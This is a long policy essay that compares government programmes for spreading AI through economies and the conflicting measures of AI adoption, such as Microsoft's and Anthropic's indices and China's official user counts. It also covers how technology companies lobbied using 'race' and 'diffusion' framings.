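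China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026 and running to 2030, repeats the six fields of AI Plus and adds cheaper compute for small companies. According to China Briefing, one of its main targets is to raise the core digital industries' share of GDP from 10.5 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030. This share measures the output of those who sell digital technology, so it could rise even if their customers gained little.

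The most concrete result so far is a network of more than 30 national pilot bases, where companies can test AI before they pay to install it. One in Jinan, run by the industrial software company Inspur Yunzhou, plans 20 demonstrations in areas such as product design and production control. If they work, other factories can copy a tested system instead of paying for their own experiments. China has also built more than 10,000 "advanced-level" smart factories, which use AI to inspect products and diagnose faults, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). In the same article, Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, says the main obstacles for manufacturers are strict requirements for data and reliability, the variety of production lines, and cost, rather than the models.

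### What Beijing counts as adoption

Beijing has given no guidance on how to measure AI penetration, as the United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank, points out. The 70 percent figure could apply to the six fields or to the whole economy. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese specialists in law or policy, and got different answers.

More recent figures on AI adoption in Chinese industry are inconsistent. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) cites the industry ministry's finding that more than 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) had adopted AI by the end of 2025. China Daily's *AI powering China's industrial evolution* cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that 47.5 percent of industrial companies were deploying large models and agents in 2025, up from 9.6 percent in 2024. IDC's figure should be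 lower than the ministry's, since large models and agents are only one kind of AI. The ministry and IDC must be counting different companies or setting different standards for what qualifies as adoption.

China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, gives an even higher figure of more than 80 percent for "key industries", according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). That figure is about industries, while the 2027 target is about devices and agents, so it doesn't show that the target was met a year early.

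A count of adopters also doesn't show how much they use AI. If 80 of 100 factories each use AI for one task in ten, the adoption rate is 80 percent, but AI is involved in only 8 percent of the tasks. A 2026 Accenture survey suggests this gap is large. Yicai Global's *As Chinese Firms Crank Up AI Adoption ROI Remains Elusive* reports that 63 percent of the companies surveyed had deployed AI assistants but implementation remained superficial.

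Some policies could raise the official rate without changing how anyone works. In June 2026, eight Chinese government departments encouraged local authorities to subsidize new smart devices, according to Xinhua's *China unveils measures to boost "AI plus consumption"* (2026). Subsidized phones and watches with AI would presumably move the country closer to its 70 percent target.

In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the German think tank MERICS, Arcesati therefore proposes output per worker in each industry as a better test than the number of robots installed. Arcesati and Sheehan both read the percentages as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. On that reading, the vagueness is less of a defect, but outsiders would learn very little if China reached 70 percent.

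Sheehan leans toward expecting AI Plus to disappoint. Government revenue fell from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025, largely because local governments make less money selling land, and many can't afford the usual subsidies. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Putting AI into a factory's production process is also much harder than connecting a restaurant to a payment app, which officials encouraged under the Internet Plus plan of 2015. However, the richest cities still have money, and the plan protects officials politically if their experiments fail. Sheehan expects most of the effect within about two years, so 2027 will be the main test of the plan.

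### The adoption half of American policy

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration said slow adoption in large, established organizations was holding back AI's benefits more than any shortage of models. It proposed sandboxes for testing AI tools, and efforts in fields such as health care and agriculture to set standards and measure how much AI raises productivity. It also wanted every federal employee whose work could benefit from a frontier language model to have access to one. Kerry and Mishra criticize the plan for saying too little about how AI would make particular industries more competitive.

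The plan set no target for the national adoption rate. The federal government has more direct control over its own agencies, and the White House budget office had already sent them two memos in April 2025. In one, it told them to appoint chief AI officers and publish strategies for using more AI. It also gave them a year to meet minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety, or stop using it. In the other, it told them to buy American AI where they could and avoid becoming dependent on one supplier.

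Price soon stopped being an obstacle. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, arranged introductory offers that gave agencies ChatGPT and Claude for $1 for a year, and Google's Gemini for even less. An agency that builds its work around a nearly free product may find it hard to leave when the price rises, which is the dependence the second memo warned about.

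In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a site that made Gemini available to about 3 million military and civilian staff.

Federal use of AI was growing quickly before the 2025 policies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 11 agencies reported 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, nearly double the number in 2023. Generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. An evaluation of the 2025 policies would have to subtract the growth already under way. It would also need more than an inventory of uses, which does not show whether, for example, a benefits claim now takes less time.

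### The EU and the UK

The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy, published in October 2025, directs about €1 billion, mostly from existing programs, to the public sector and to industries from health care to defense. The Commission wants organizations to consider AI first when they have a problem to solve, and is turning its digital innovation hubs into centers where small companies can try AI with expert help. The EU has roughly 26 million small and medium-sized companies, so the money would come to less than €40 for each. It can pay for demonstrations and advice, but hardly for the reorganization that takes most of the time. Member states also run their own programs. France told every ministry in February 2025 to draw up an AI roadmap, according to Alibaba Cloud's *数字政府2.0* (2026), a presentation on digital government.

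The EU's AI Act requires each member state to take part in at least one regulatory sandbox. These sandboxes help with legal uncertainty that the act partly created.

The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, made 50 recommendations in January 2025. Its method for public services is "Scan, Pilot, Scale", which means looking for promising tools, testing them quickly, and spreading the ones that work. A year later the government said it had completed 38 of the 50 actions. These actions are tasks for the government itself, such as setting up programs, so completing them does not show that public services have improved.

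British departments have published unusually frank evaluations of AI trials. From October to December 2024, about 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, or around 6 percent of their working time. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own 1,000 licenses over the same months and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Copilot users summarized reports faster and better, but analyzed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The models have improved greatly since then, but the method is still worth copying because the department compared finished work as well as asking staff to estimate the time they had saved.

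Scaling up is harder, partly because an AI assistant is of little use to a tax official if outdated computer systems keep it from reading the tax records. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that an estimated 28 percent of central government computer systems were outdated, and that many of the riskiest had no funding for repairs.

### Singapore and South Korea

Singapore concentrates on paying companies to adopt AI. In the 2026 budget, the government announced national AI missions in advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and health care, and offered six months of free access to premium AI tools to people who take selected courses. For two years, companies can also deduct four times what they spend on AI from their taxable income, on up to S$50,000 of spending a year. At Singapore's corporate tax rate of 17 percent, a company that spends the full S$50,000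 in a year saves S$34,000 in tax instead of the usual S$8,500, if it has enough taxable profit.

Singapore offered the same fourfold deduction in the 2010s through its Productivity and Innovation Credit, which covered equipment and training and let companies take cash instead. Some businesses claimed cash for purchases they had never made, and the tax authority took many of them to court. The new scheme's lower ceiling and narrower purpose limit the damage from false claims, but officials will still have to decide whether subscriptions marketed as AI qualify.

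South Korea spends more and gives a larger share to developers. Its 2026 budget included about 10 trillion won (roughly $7 billion) for AI, around three times the previous year's amount. It also has experience with adoption targets. From 2014 the government helped small manufacturers install digital production systems, and by 2022 it had reached its goal of 30,000 "smart factories". Most were at the most basic level, which can mean little more than recording production data electronically. The program put computers into factories that had none, but later governments have had to pay again to get those factories to do more with them.

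### Compute for users and for developers

Domestic compute is the part of these programs that most clearly also serves a frontier lead. The same data center can run a hospital's software or train a national model, and governments often cite both purposes when they announce one.

The State Council's AI Plus document calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and extremely large computing clusters, and the Five-Year Plan mentions exploring paths to general AI. Other parts of the compute policy are about wider use. China is building a national network through which companies can rent spare capacity in underused data centers. The central government has also taken more control over where new centers go, because local governments were building them without checking demand or the electricity supply, as Osaji explains.

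The two purposes can conflict. Arcesati reports that Beijing is encouraging data centers to switch from American chips to Chinese ones. This brings customers to Huawei, but it makes AI more expensive for the factories that AI Plus is supposed to help, as long as Chinese chips remain scarce and less capable.

Europe's announced funding has a similar imbalance. The Commission has proposed a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" big enough to train frontier models, 20 times the amount in Apply AI. The UK plans to expand its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and South Korea has financed competing teams to build domestic models. Small businesses will get very little from this spending, even if a finance ministry calls all of it adoption spending.

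### Evidence from earlier programs

The closest precedents are extension programs, in which the state sends advisers to help businesses use technology that already exists. The best studied is the US Manufacturing Extension Partnership, whose centers advise small manufacturers. In *Evaluating the Impact of Manufacturing Extension on Productivity Growth* (1999), Ron Jarmin of the US Census Bureau found that clients' labor productivity grew between 3.4 and 16 percent more than that of other plants from 1987 to 1992. Clifford Lipscomb and colleagues (2018) also found generally positive effects, especially for plants with fewer than 20 workers, although results varied by industry and type of service.

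Neither study can fully rule out the possibility that managers who ask for help would have improved anyway. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does Management Matter?* (2013) by randomly choosing which Indian textile plants got months of free, intensive consulting. Productivity at those plants rose 17 percent in the first year. When the researchers returned about nine years later, the plants had dropped roughly half of the new practices but were still better managed than the others.

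Giving technology away is much less reliable. In the experiment described in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), David Atkin and colleagues gave soccer-ball makers in Pakistan a cutting tool that wasted less material, but few used it. Workers who cut the material were paid by the piece, and learning the new tool would have slowed them down, so they told the owners it didn't work well. When the researchers offered workers a month's pay for showing that they could use the tool, more companies adopted it. If a ministry buys AI licenses for staff who expect the software to eliminate their jobs, the staff will probably also report that it doesn't work well.

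These results favor patient, face-to-face help over discounts and free licenses, but providing that help to millions of companies is expensive. AI may eventually do some of the advising. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership has the best evidence behind it of the American programs, but the Trump administration's 2026 budget request proposed ending its federal support.

### Token use, hasty use and unnecessary subsidies

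Chinese officials worry about symbolic uses of AI as much as foreign critics do. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), written with the planning agency, tells government offices to avoid "digital formalism", including forcing people to use AI and blindly pursuing the newest technology. Counties should normally use models provided by higher levels of government instead of building their own. The guidelines are a sensible correction, but they conflict with the incentive that drives AI Plus, because officials who want promotion still need visible achievements.

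Hasty use can do more harm than token use. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme automatically demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, based on a crude and unlawful estimate of their income. The scheme involved no machine learning. A more capable system might have made fewer mistakes, but the government would still have put the burden of proof on recipients. China's guidelines limit AI to a supporting role and call for safeguards, such as human review, on answers to the public. The American memo is stricter, if agencies enforce it against themselves, because it requires them to stop using AI that fails its safeguards. Waiting also does harm, because a backlog of unprocessed claims leaves people without money.

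Some economists would leave companies alone, since a company that stands to profit from AI has every reason to buy it. The value of a subsidy then depends on how many recipients would have bought AI without it. If the government pays each adopter *s*, and a share *a* would have adopted anyway, each additional adopter costs

*s* / (1 − *a*)

With a subsidy of $10,000, each additional adopter costs $20,000 if half of the recipients would have adopted AI anyway, and $100,000 if nine in ten would have. As AI gets cheaper and better known, the share who would have adopted it anyway rises, and general subsidies become worse value.

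The case for intervention is stronger when something other than price holds back adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies invest too little in things that benefit everyone, and a ministry has no competitors to force it to improve. Small companies often don't know what to buy, and a discount may not help with that. In 2022 the UK's Help to Grow: Digital scheme offered small companies up to £5,000 off approved business software. The government hoped to reach 100,000 of them but closed the scheme after about a year because so few applied.

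## Measuring how far AI has spread in each country

A government that pays for adoption needs to know whether its country is ahead or behind, but measures of adoption conflict. Microsoft's estimates ranked China 69th in the world in early 2026. A few months later, a Chinese government agency reported that more than half of the population used generative AI.

Part of the confusion comes from treating access, extent, intensity and diffusion capacity as the same thing. Access is whether people could use AI if they wanted to, which requires electricity, an internet connection and an AI provider that serves their country. Extent is the share of people or companies that use AI at all, and intensity is how much of their time or work involves it. Diffusion capacity is how much further AI use could spread.

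The share of a country's people who use AI can be much lower than the share among those with internet access. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 12 percent of working-age people in Zambia used AI, compared with 34 percent of those with an internet connection. More training would do little for Zambians who are offline.

### Late arrival and shallow use

Economists have long distinguished how late a technology reaches a country from how much the country ends up using it. On a graph of use over time, a later arrival shifts the whole curve to the right, while lighter use makes it level off lower. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in 2010 that countries had adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention.

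Comin and Martí Mestieri then tracked both differences over two centuries, in the study whose estimates of income gaps support Ding's theory. Adoption delays shrank from about 120 years for steam and motor ships to less than ten for the internet. Over the same period, rich and poor countries grew further apart in how intensively they used the technologies they had adopted. Later adoption in poor countries explains much of the divergence in incomes during the 19th century, while less intensive use explains most of it in the 20th.

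Chatbots reached most countries within months of ChatGPT's release in 2022. If AI follows the pattern of earlier technologies, how intensively a country uses it will matter far more than when it arrived. Most international rankings, however, measure how widely AI is used rather than how intensively.

### Many American users, few assisted hours

The best data on how intensively people use AI come from the United States. The *Normal Technology* essay cites an August 2024 survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which found that 40 percent of adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Both figures can be true because someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user but adds nothing to the assisted working hours.

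Both figures are now out of date. Marginal Revolution's *AI-assisted time saved at work so far* (2025) quotes a later range of 1 to 5 percent of hours. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) puts the share at 5.7 percent in August 2025, up from 4.1 percent nine months earlier. By then about 55 percent of adults under 65 used generative AI. The writer Dror Poleg reports that in the second quarter of 2026, nearly four in ten employed adults had used it for work in the past week. The share of assisted hours is still rising, according to the FRED Blog.

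The estimates of hours are rough because people choose from broad answers, such as "15 minutes to 1 hour" a day. If someone who worked 40 hours used AI on two days and chose that answer for both, AI assisted between half an hour and two hours of the work, or 1.25 to 5 percent. FRED, the public database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports the midpoint, about 3 percent in this example.

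AI use also varies widely within occupations. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that more than 80 percent of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40 percent have at least half. For individual job tasks, the share falls much more steeply between the same two thresholds, from more than 40 percent to less than 3 percent. The underlying paper, by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), concludes that knowing who adopts AI may matter as much as knowing which tasks it can help with. A country could therefore gain a lot if workers who are slower to adopt AI copied their colleagues, even without better models.

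### Microsoft's estimates

Microsoft publishes the broadest international comparison, covering 147 economies. Among Windows users who let the company collect data from their computers, its researchers calculate the share who visited sites such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. They leave out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month. Then they scale the result by how many people have computers and how much of the country's web traffic comes from phones.

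In some countries, especially in Europe, most users refuse to share their data. For these countries, Misra and colleagues blend the national figure with the global average, which gets more weight when fewer people share. Suppose 40 percent of observed users in a country use AI, the global average is 15 percent, and users there share data at half the usual rate. The blended figure is 27.5 percent. This protects against small, unrepresentative samples, but it also moves countries with high use down the ranking.

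In the first quarter of 2026, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) ranked first and the United States 21st. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts Singapore second that quarter, at 63.4 percent, and China at 16.4 percent. In the second quarter, the UAE rose to 73.3 percent and Singapore to 64.3 percent, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). IT Home's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports that the United States reached 33.0 percent and stayed 21st.

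Small differences in measured adoption can shift the American rank by several places. In the first quarter, six countries were within about one percentage point of the United States, which would have ranked 19th with a rate one point higher and 24th with a rate one point lower.

The Chinese figure is much less reliable. Misra and colleagues warn that their data for China are incomplete, and the list of AI services they published in 2025 omits ByteDance's Doubao, the country's most popular AI app. Their paper also gives two estimates for China. A chart shows the share rising to 20 percent, or about 195 million people, after DeepSeek released R1, while the main table gives 15.4 percent, presumably because it averages in earlier months.

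Microsoft's estimates also look low for the rest of the world. Its global figure for the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 percent, comes to about a billion people. OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users alone exceed that, and in October Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The companies' totals include children, retired people and probably some duplicate accounts, and adding them together would double-count people who use both products. But the American survey also suggests that Microsoft's estimates are low, since it found about twice as many users in 2025 as Microsoft did. Microsoft's ranking could still be roughly right if its method misses a similar share of users everywhere, which is a reasonable assumption for Canada but not for China.

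### Anthropic's usage index

Anthropic measures how much each country uses Claude relative to its size. Its index is

share of global Claude use / share of working-age population

According to Anthropic's *Geography*, the United States accounted for 21.6 percent of global Claude use and has about 6 percent of the working-age people in the countries Anthropic covers. Its index is therefore 21.6 / 6, or 3.6, which means Americans use Claude 3.6 times as much as would be expected from their share of that population.

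A country's score depends on which countries are included. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so China has no score. If Anthropic compared the United States with the working-age population of the whole world, the US share of that population would fall to about 4 percent and its score would rise above 5, even if Americans used Claude no more than they do now.

In its September 2025 report, Anthropic scored countries on AI use relative to population, giving Singapore 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36 and India 0.27. India still ranked second in total use because of its large population. A 2026 edition found that use was becoming more concentrated. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48 percent of population-adjusted use, up from 45 percent, according to The Decoder.

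The index combines how many people use Claude with how much each person uses it, so a country can score highly because many people use it a little or because a few programmers use it all day. It also covers only Claude, so a country where everyone switched to Gemini would appear to have stopped using AI. The logs also don't record what people do with Claude's answers, which is partly why Anthropic (2026) began surveying users in April.

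### Surveys of companies

Government statisticians avoid the problem of missing products by asking companies directly, but the answers depend on the wording. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Until late 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 10 percent said yes. When it asked instead about AI used in any business function, about 17 percent said yes. Companies' use of AI had hardly changed in those weeks, but the broader question also counted uses such as an accountant's chatbot.

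Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks companies with at least ten employees every year whether they use specific AI technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation. The share using at least one rose from 13.5 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2025. Denmark had the highest share, at 42 percent, and Romania the lowest, at about 5 percent. The EU's figure is higher than the American one, but this does not show that Europe is ahead, because the American survey includes businesses with fewer than ten employees, which tend to adopt AI more slowly.

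These surveys usually count a corner shop and a bank as one company each. If a country had nine companies with 10 workers each and one with 910, and only the largest used AI, the adoption rate would be 10 percent of companies, even though that company employed 91 percent of the workers.

AI use can also be high among a country's individuals but low among its companies. France ranks fifth in the world in Microsoft's data on individuals, far ahead of Denmark, but in Eurostat's 2024 survey about 10 percent of French companies used AI, compared with 28 percent of Danish ones. Singapore has a similar gap. Its government found that only 14.5 percent of small and medium-sized companies used AI in 2024, though the figure for larger companies was 62.5 percent. Employees who use a chatbot on their own initiative raise a country's figure in Microsoft's data even if their employers have changed nothing.

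### China's official count

The China Internet Network Information Center, a government agency, counted 515 million generative AI users in June 2025 (TechNode, 2025). The count reached 602 million that December, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026), and more than 700 million by June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The last figure is an estimate (Wang, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, 2026).

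The agency divides its count by the whole population, while Microsoft uses only people aged 15 to 64. If a fifth of the 700 million users are outside those ages, about 58 percent of working-age Chinese use AI, more than three times Microsoft's estimate.

A private research company's figures make much of the official count believable, though the count deserves some suspicion because the Chinese government wants AI Plus to succeed. TechNode (2026) reports that QuestMobile found 499 million monthly users of Chinese AI apps in May 2026, 382 million of them on Doubao. QuestMobile counts AI features built into phones and other apps separately, which may explain part of the remaining difference between its count and the official one.

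Neither count is evidence of deep use. QuestMobile's users opened their apps about 93 times a month but spent only 183 minutes on them, or about two minutes each time. In the official survey, 76 percent of users used AI to answer questions, while 32.5 percent used it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides, according to CCTV News' *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026).

### Readiness indices

Readiness indices try to measure a country's capacity to adopt AI. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, published in 2024, scores 174 economies from 0 to 1 on digital infrastructure, skills and labor policy, innovation, and regulation. It gives the four areas equal weight, though nobody knows whether they are equally important. Most of its data predate the spread of chatbots.

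Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool covers only 36 countries and focuses on indicators such as research papers, private investment and patents, so it measures AI development more than use. Its scores are largely totals rather than per-person amounts, which favors big countries.

| Measure | United States | China | Singapore | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, share of people using AI, early 2026 | 31.3% (21st) | 16.4% (69th) | 63.4% (2nd) | 70.1% (1st) |
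| IMF preparedness, 2023 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Stanford vibrancy, 2023 | 1st | 2nd | 10th | 5th |

The UAE shows how poorly preparedness can predict use. The IMF scored it slightly below China and well below the United States, yet Microsoft estimates that the share of people who use AI is more than twice as high in the UAE as in the United States. Preparedness may better predict how deeply companies use AI, but there are no comparable international data to test this.

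### Why the rankings disagree

The largest differences between estimates come from products that some of them have no data on. TechNode reported in 2025 that more than 90 percent of Chinese users rely mainly on domestic models, so any ranking built on American companies' records will miss most of them. Open-weight models create a similar gap in every country. A hospital that downloads Qwen and runs it on its own machines sends no record to Microsoft, Anthropic or Alibaba, even if all its doctors use it. Company records therefore probably understate use most in organizations that keep their data in-house, such as banks, hospitals and ministries. A survey of those organizations would count this use if the respondent knew about the model.

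Definitions of use also vary. A person might count as a user for having used AI once in six months, in the past week or on a work computer. A company might count if one employee uses AI, or only if it puts AI into its products. China's target for the "penetration" of AI devices and agents is a different measure from any of these.

Some figures count AI use under the country that built the model, when it should be counted where the user is. The Chinese agency's report notes that the six most-used models on a global ranking all came from Chinese teams. This is good evidence of demand for Chinese models, but it doesn't measure adoption in China, because a programmer in Ohio who uses one adds to American adoption.

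### Which claims the data support

The UAE and Singapore have unusually high shares of AI users. For Singapore, Microsoft's and Anthropic's data agree, although the companies collect them in very different ways. The UAE's first place depends more on Microsoft's data. But both countries are small, rich and highly urban, so a large American city might be a fairer comparison than the whole United States. People in Washington, DC, use Claude 3.8 times as much as the city's share of the American population would predict.

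China almost certainly has the most users. QuestMobile's figure of 499 million is larger than the population of the United States, so even a large error would not change the ranking.

It is much harder to tell whether AI use is more common in the United States or China. The American survey found that about 55 percent of adults under 65 used AI in August 2025. The Chinese agency's count implies a similar or slightly higher share for mid-2026, but the American share had probably risen by then. Microsoft ranks China 69th, which is not a credible description of AI use there. It ranks the United States 21st, which supports the weaker claim that Americans use AI less than people in several other rich countries. Misra and colleagues also found that American use was lower than the country's income would predict.

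It is not yet clear whether the United States or China uses AI more intensively. If AI assists 5.7 percent of American working hours, that is about ten hours a month for each full-time worker, including those who never use it. Users of Chinese AI apps average about three hours a month. The American figure is much higher, but it comes from people's memories of their work, while the Chinese figure comes from time recorded in apps, many of them on phones. The Chinese figure also leaves out most AI that runs inside office software or a factory's own systems. Ding's claim that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI is mainly about this deeper use by companies, so neither China's 700 million users nor America's strong readiness scores show whether it is true.

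## What companies gain from each framing

Data on AI use do little to show which framing is right, and companies with money at stake have been quick to tell governments which one to choose. Many submitted their requests publicly in early 2025, when the White House asked for advice on what became its AI Action Plan. The official page for the replies, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, gives the plan's purpose as sustaining and enhancing "America's AI dominance". A company that wrote about winning a race was therefore partly repeating the government's words.

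What a company sells is a fairly good guide to the arguments it makes.

| Type of company | What it can gain from talk of a lead | What it can gain from talk of wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Light regulation, help with electricity and data centers, limits on Chinese rivals | Government contracts and foreign customers |
| Chip makers | Support for domestic factories and research | Permission to sell almost everywhere |
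| Cloud and software companies | Faster permits for data centers | Training programs, public-sector sales, looser export rules |
| Defense suppliers | Urgent, custom-built projects | Contracts to modernize routine military work |

Large companies can belong in several rows. Google, for instance, trains frontier models, designs chips and rents out cloud computing.

### What they asked the White House for

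OpenAI used both framings in one document and would profit from both arguments. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American ones lost the protection of fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Fair use is the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. On exports, Lehane wanted America to be "winning diffusion", with as much of the world as possible building on American systems.

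Lehane also asked for federal protection from state laws on frontier models, in return for voluntary cooperation with the government. Data centers would get faster permits, possibly with a national security waiver from environmental review, and the government would help finance them. China would lose access to more kinds of chips. Lehane also wanted agencies to approve AI tools faster, and suggested favoring suppliers whose own model ranks in the top 20 on a recognized test. OpenAI would easily qualify, but most small software companies don't have their own model.

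Anthropic (2025) asked for controls on the H20 chip and for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. It also asked for a review of the rule that let buyers in many countries order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a license. These requests are lead-centric, but Anthropic also wanted the government to add AI to every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, which would create a very large market for Claude.

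Google's complaint about export controls was tied to its cloud business. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) says the Biden administration's rules put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It also urges agencies to rely less on "legacy vendors" and to consider acting against anticompetitive licensing and bundling. That passage names no company, but Google has long made the same complaint about Microsoft. A policy for spreading AI through government could therefore also take business from a competitor.

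Microsoft's case was the closest to Ding's. Smith (2025), the company's president, told the Senate in *Winning the AI Race* that the countries that gained most from general-purpose technologies such as electricity were not necessarily the ones that invented them. He wanted a national effort to teach AI skills, more government use of AI, and an end to numerical caps on chip exports to countries such as Poland and India. Microsoft sells the software that workers would learn to use, and it runs data centers in more than 40 countries.

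Ding's history may be right even though it suits Microsoft, but Smith's evidence about the product warrants more caution. In a six-week trial at the Texas transportation department, staff reported that an AI assistant saved them 12 hours a week. British civil servants who tried Microsoft's Copilot estimated that it saved them a little over two hours a week.

Meta gives away models that its competitors sell. It called open-source models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" in a passage quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. It also warned that export controls on them would let Chinese companies set the standard. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports that Meta wanted government agencies to use open models wherever possible. In September 2025, Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* described an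 agreement for agencies to use its Llama models as a crucial step toward American leadership.

Platformer, whose author has a partner at Anthropic, notes that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek's success to justify policies they had sought before DeepSeek was well known. It also calls OpenAI's claim about copyright absurd. If training data really decided the race, the government could pay for licenses, which would give American companies the data and compensate writers.

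Defense suppliers gain when officials feel they must act quickly. Scale AI, which supplies training data, has Pentagon contracts. In March 2026 its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told a House subcommittee that "winning requires a whole-of-government approach", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Robotics Need US Strategy to Stave Off China, Industry Says* (2026). He also recommended investigating Chinese robotics data as a security matter. An investigation might find a real danger, but it might also discourage customers from buying a competitor's data.

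### Nvidia's stake in China

Buntz (2025) reports in *Nvidia resumes China AI chip sales amid U.S. policy reversal* that China accounted for 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue, or about $17 billion, in the fiscal year before the 2025 restrictions. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said China's AI market could soon be worth $50 billion a year, so Nvidia stood to lose more than its existing sales there. A stronger Huawei would also threaten Nvidia in other countries.

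Nvidia's total revenue rose by about 65 percent in the following fiscal year, even though its share of the Chinese market for advanced chips collapsed. This weakens the argument that Nvidia needs Chinese customers to pay for its research, but it does not address the argument that Huawei will grow stronger without American competition.

Huang adjusted his message to his audience. In Beijing in July 2025, he praised Chinese open-source AI as a catalyst for global progress. That November he told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race, then said in a statement that it was vital for America to win by attracting the world's developers. In 2026 he told the Senate that America should always get the best chips first. These statements can be reconciled, but each one supports selling more chips.

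The US government also has a financial interest. If Nvidia's annual sales in China returned to $17 billion, all from chips covered by the 25 percent charge, the government would collect more than $4 billion a year.

Nvidia announced on November 12, 2026 that Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board, effective immediately. The company gave no reason and made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive. Accounts of the December 3 Senate hearing contradict this by still calling Huang the chief executive. Nvidia has the same commercial interest in China whoever runs the company.

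### Lobbying and campaign money

Eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). That total covers everything they lobbied on, including taxes and privacy. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favors regulation, counted only lobbyists who mentioned data centers in their filings and found that they rose from 78 in 2023 to 406 in 2025. These filings show which subjects companies care about but not which side they took or whether they mentioned China.

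Groups on both sides of the AI debate in the 2026 midterm campaign said that their policies would keep America ahead. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted one national policy instead of differing state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supported candidates who wanted AI safeguards and chip controls.

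### How talk of a race entered policy

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research by its author with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, traces the argument through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Early examples include an essay against AI safety regulation by the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI, and a letter to President Trump from Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI.

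China also appeared in a different argument against regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, quotes a warning against "adopting the Chinese model approach" to regulation. In this argument, America should regulate less to avoid resembling China, rather than to beat it as in the usual race argument.

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), arguing that the race for global dominance began as a fiction and that many who promote it benefit directly. This is a reasonable description of a race to superintelligence, since Beijing does not appear to have begun a national drive for it. It is less convincing about industrial competition, because China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Officials also did not need companies to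 make them worry about China. The same paper quotes an account of private conversations with President Biden's senior officials, which kept returning to China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel it has to once the idea of a race takes hold.

The clearest attempt to turn the argument into law was a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House passed in May 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Trump later tried something similar by executive order, and by early 2026 Congress had still passed no significant AI regulation, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026).

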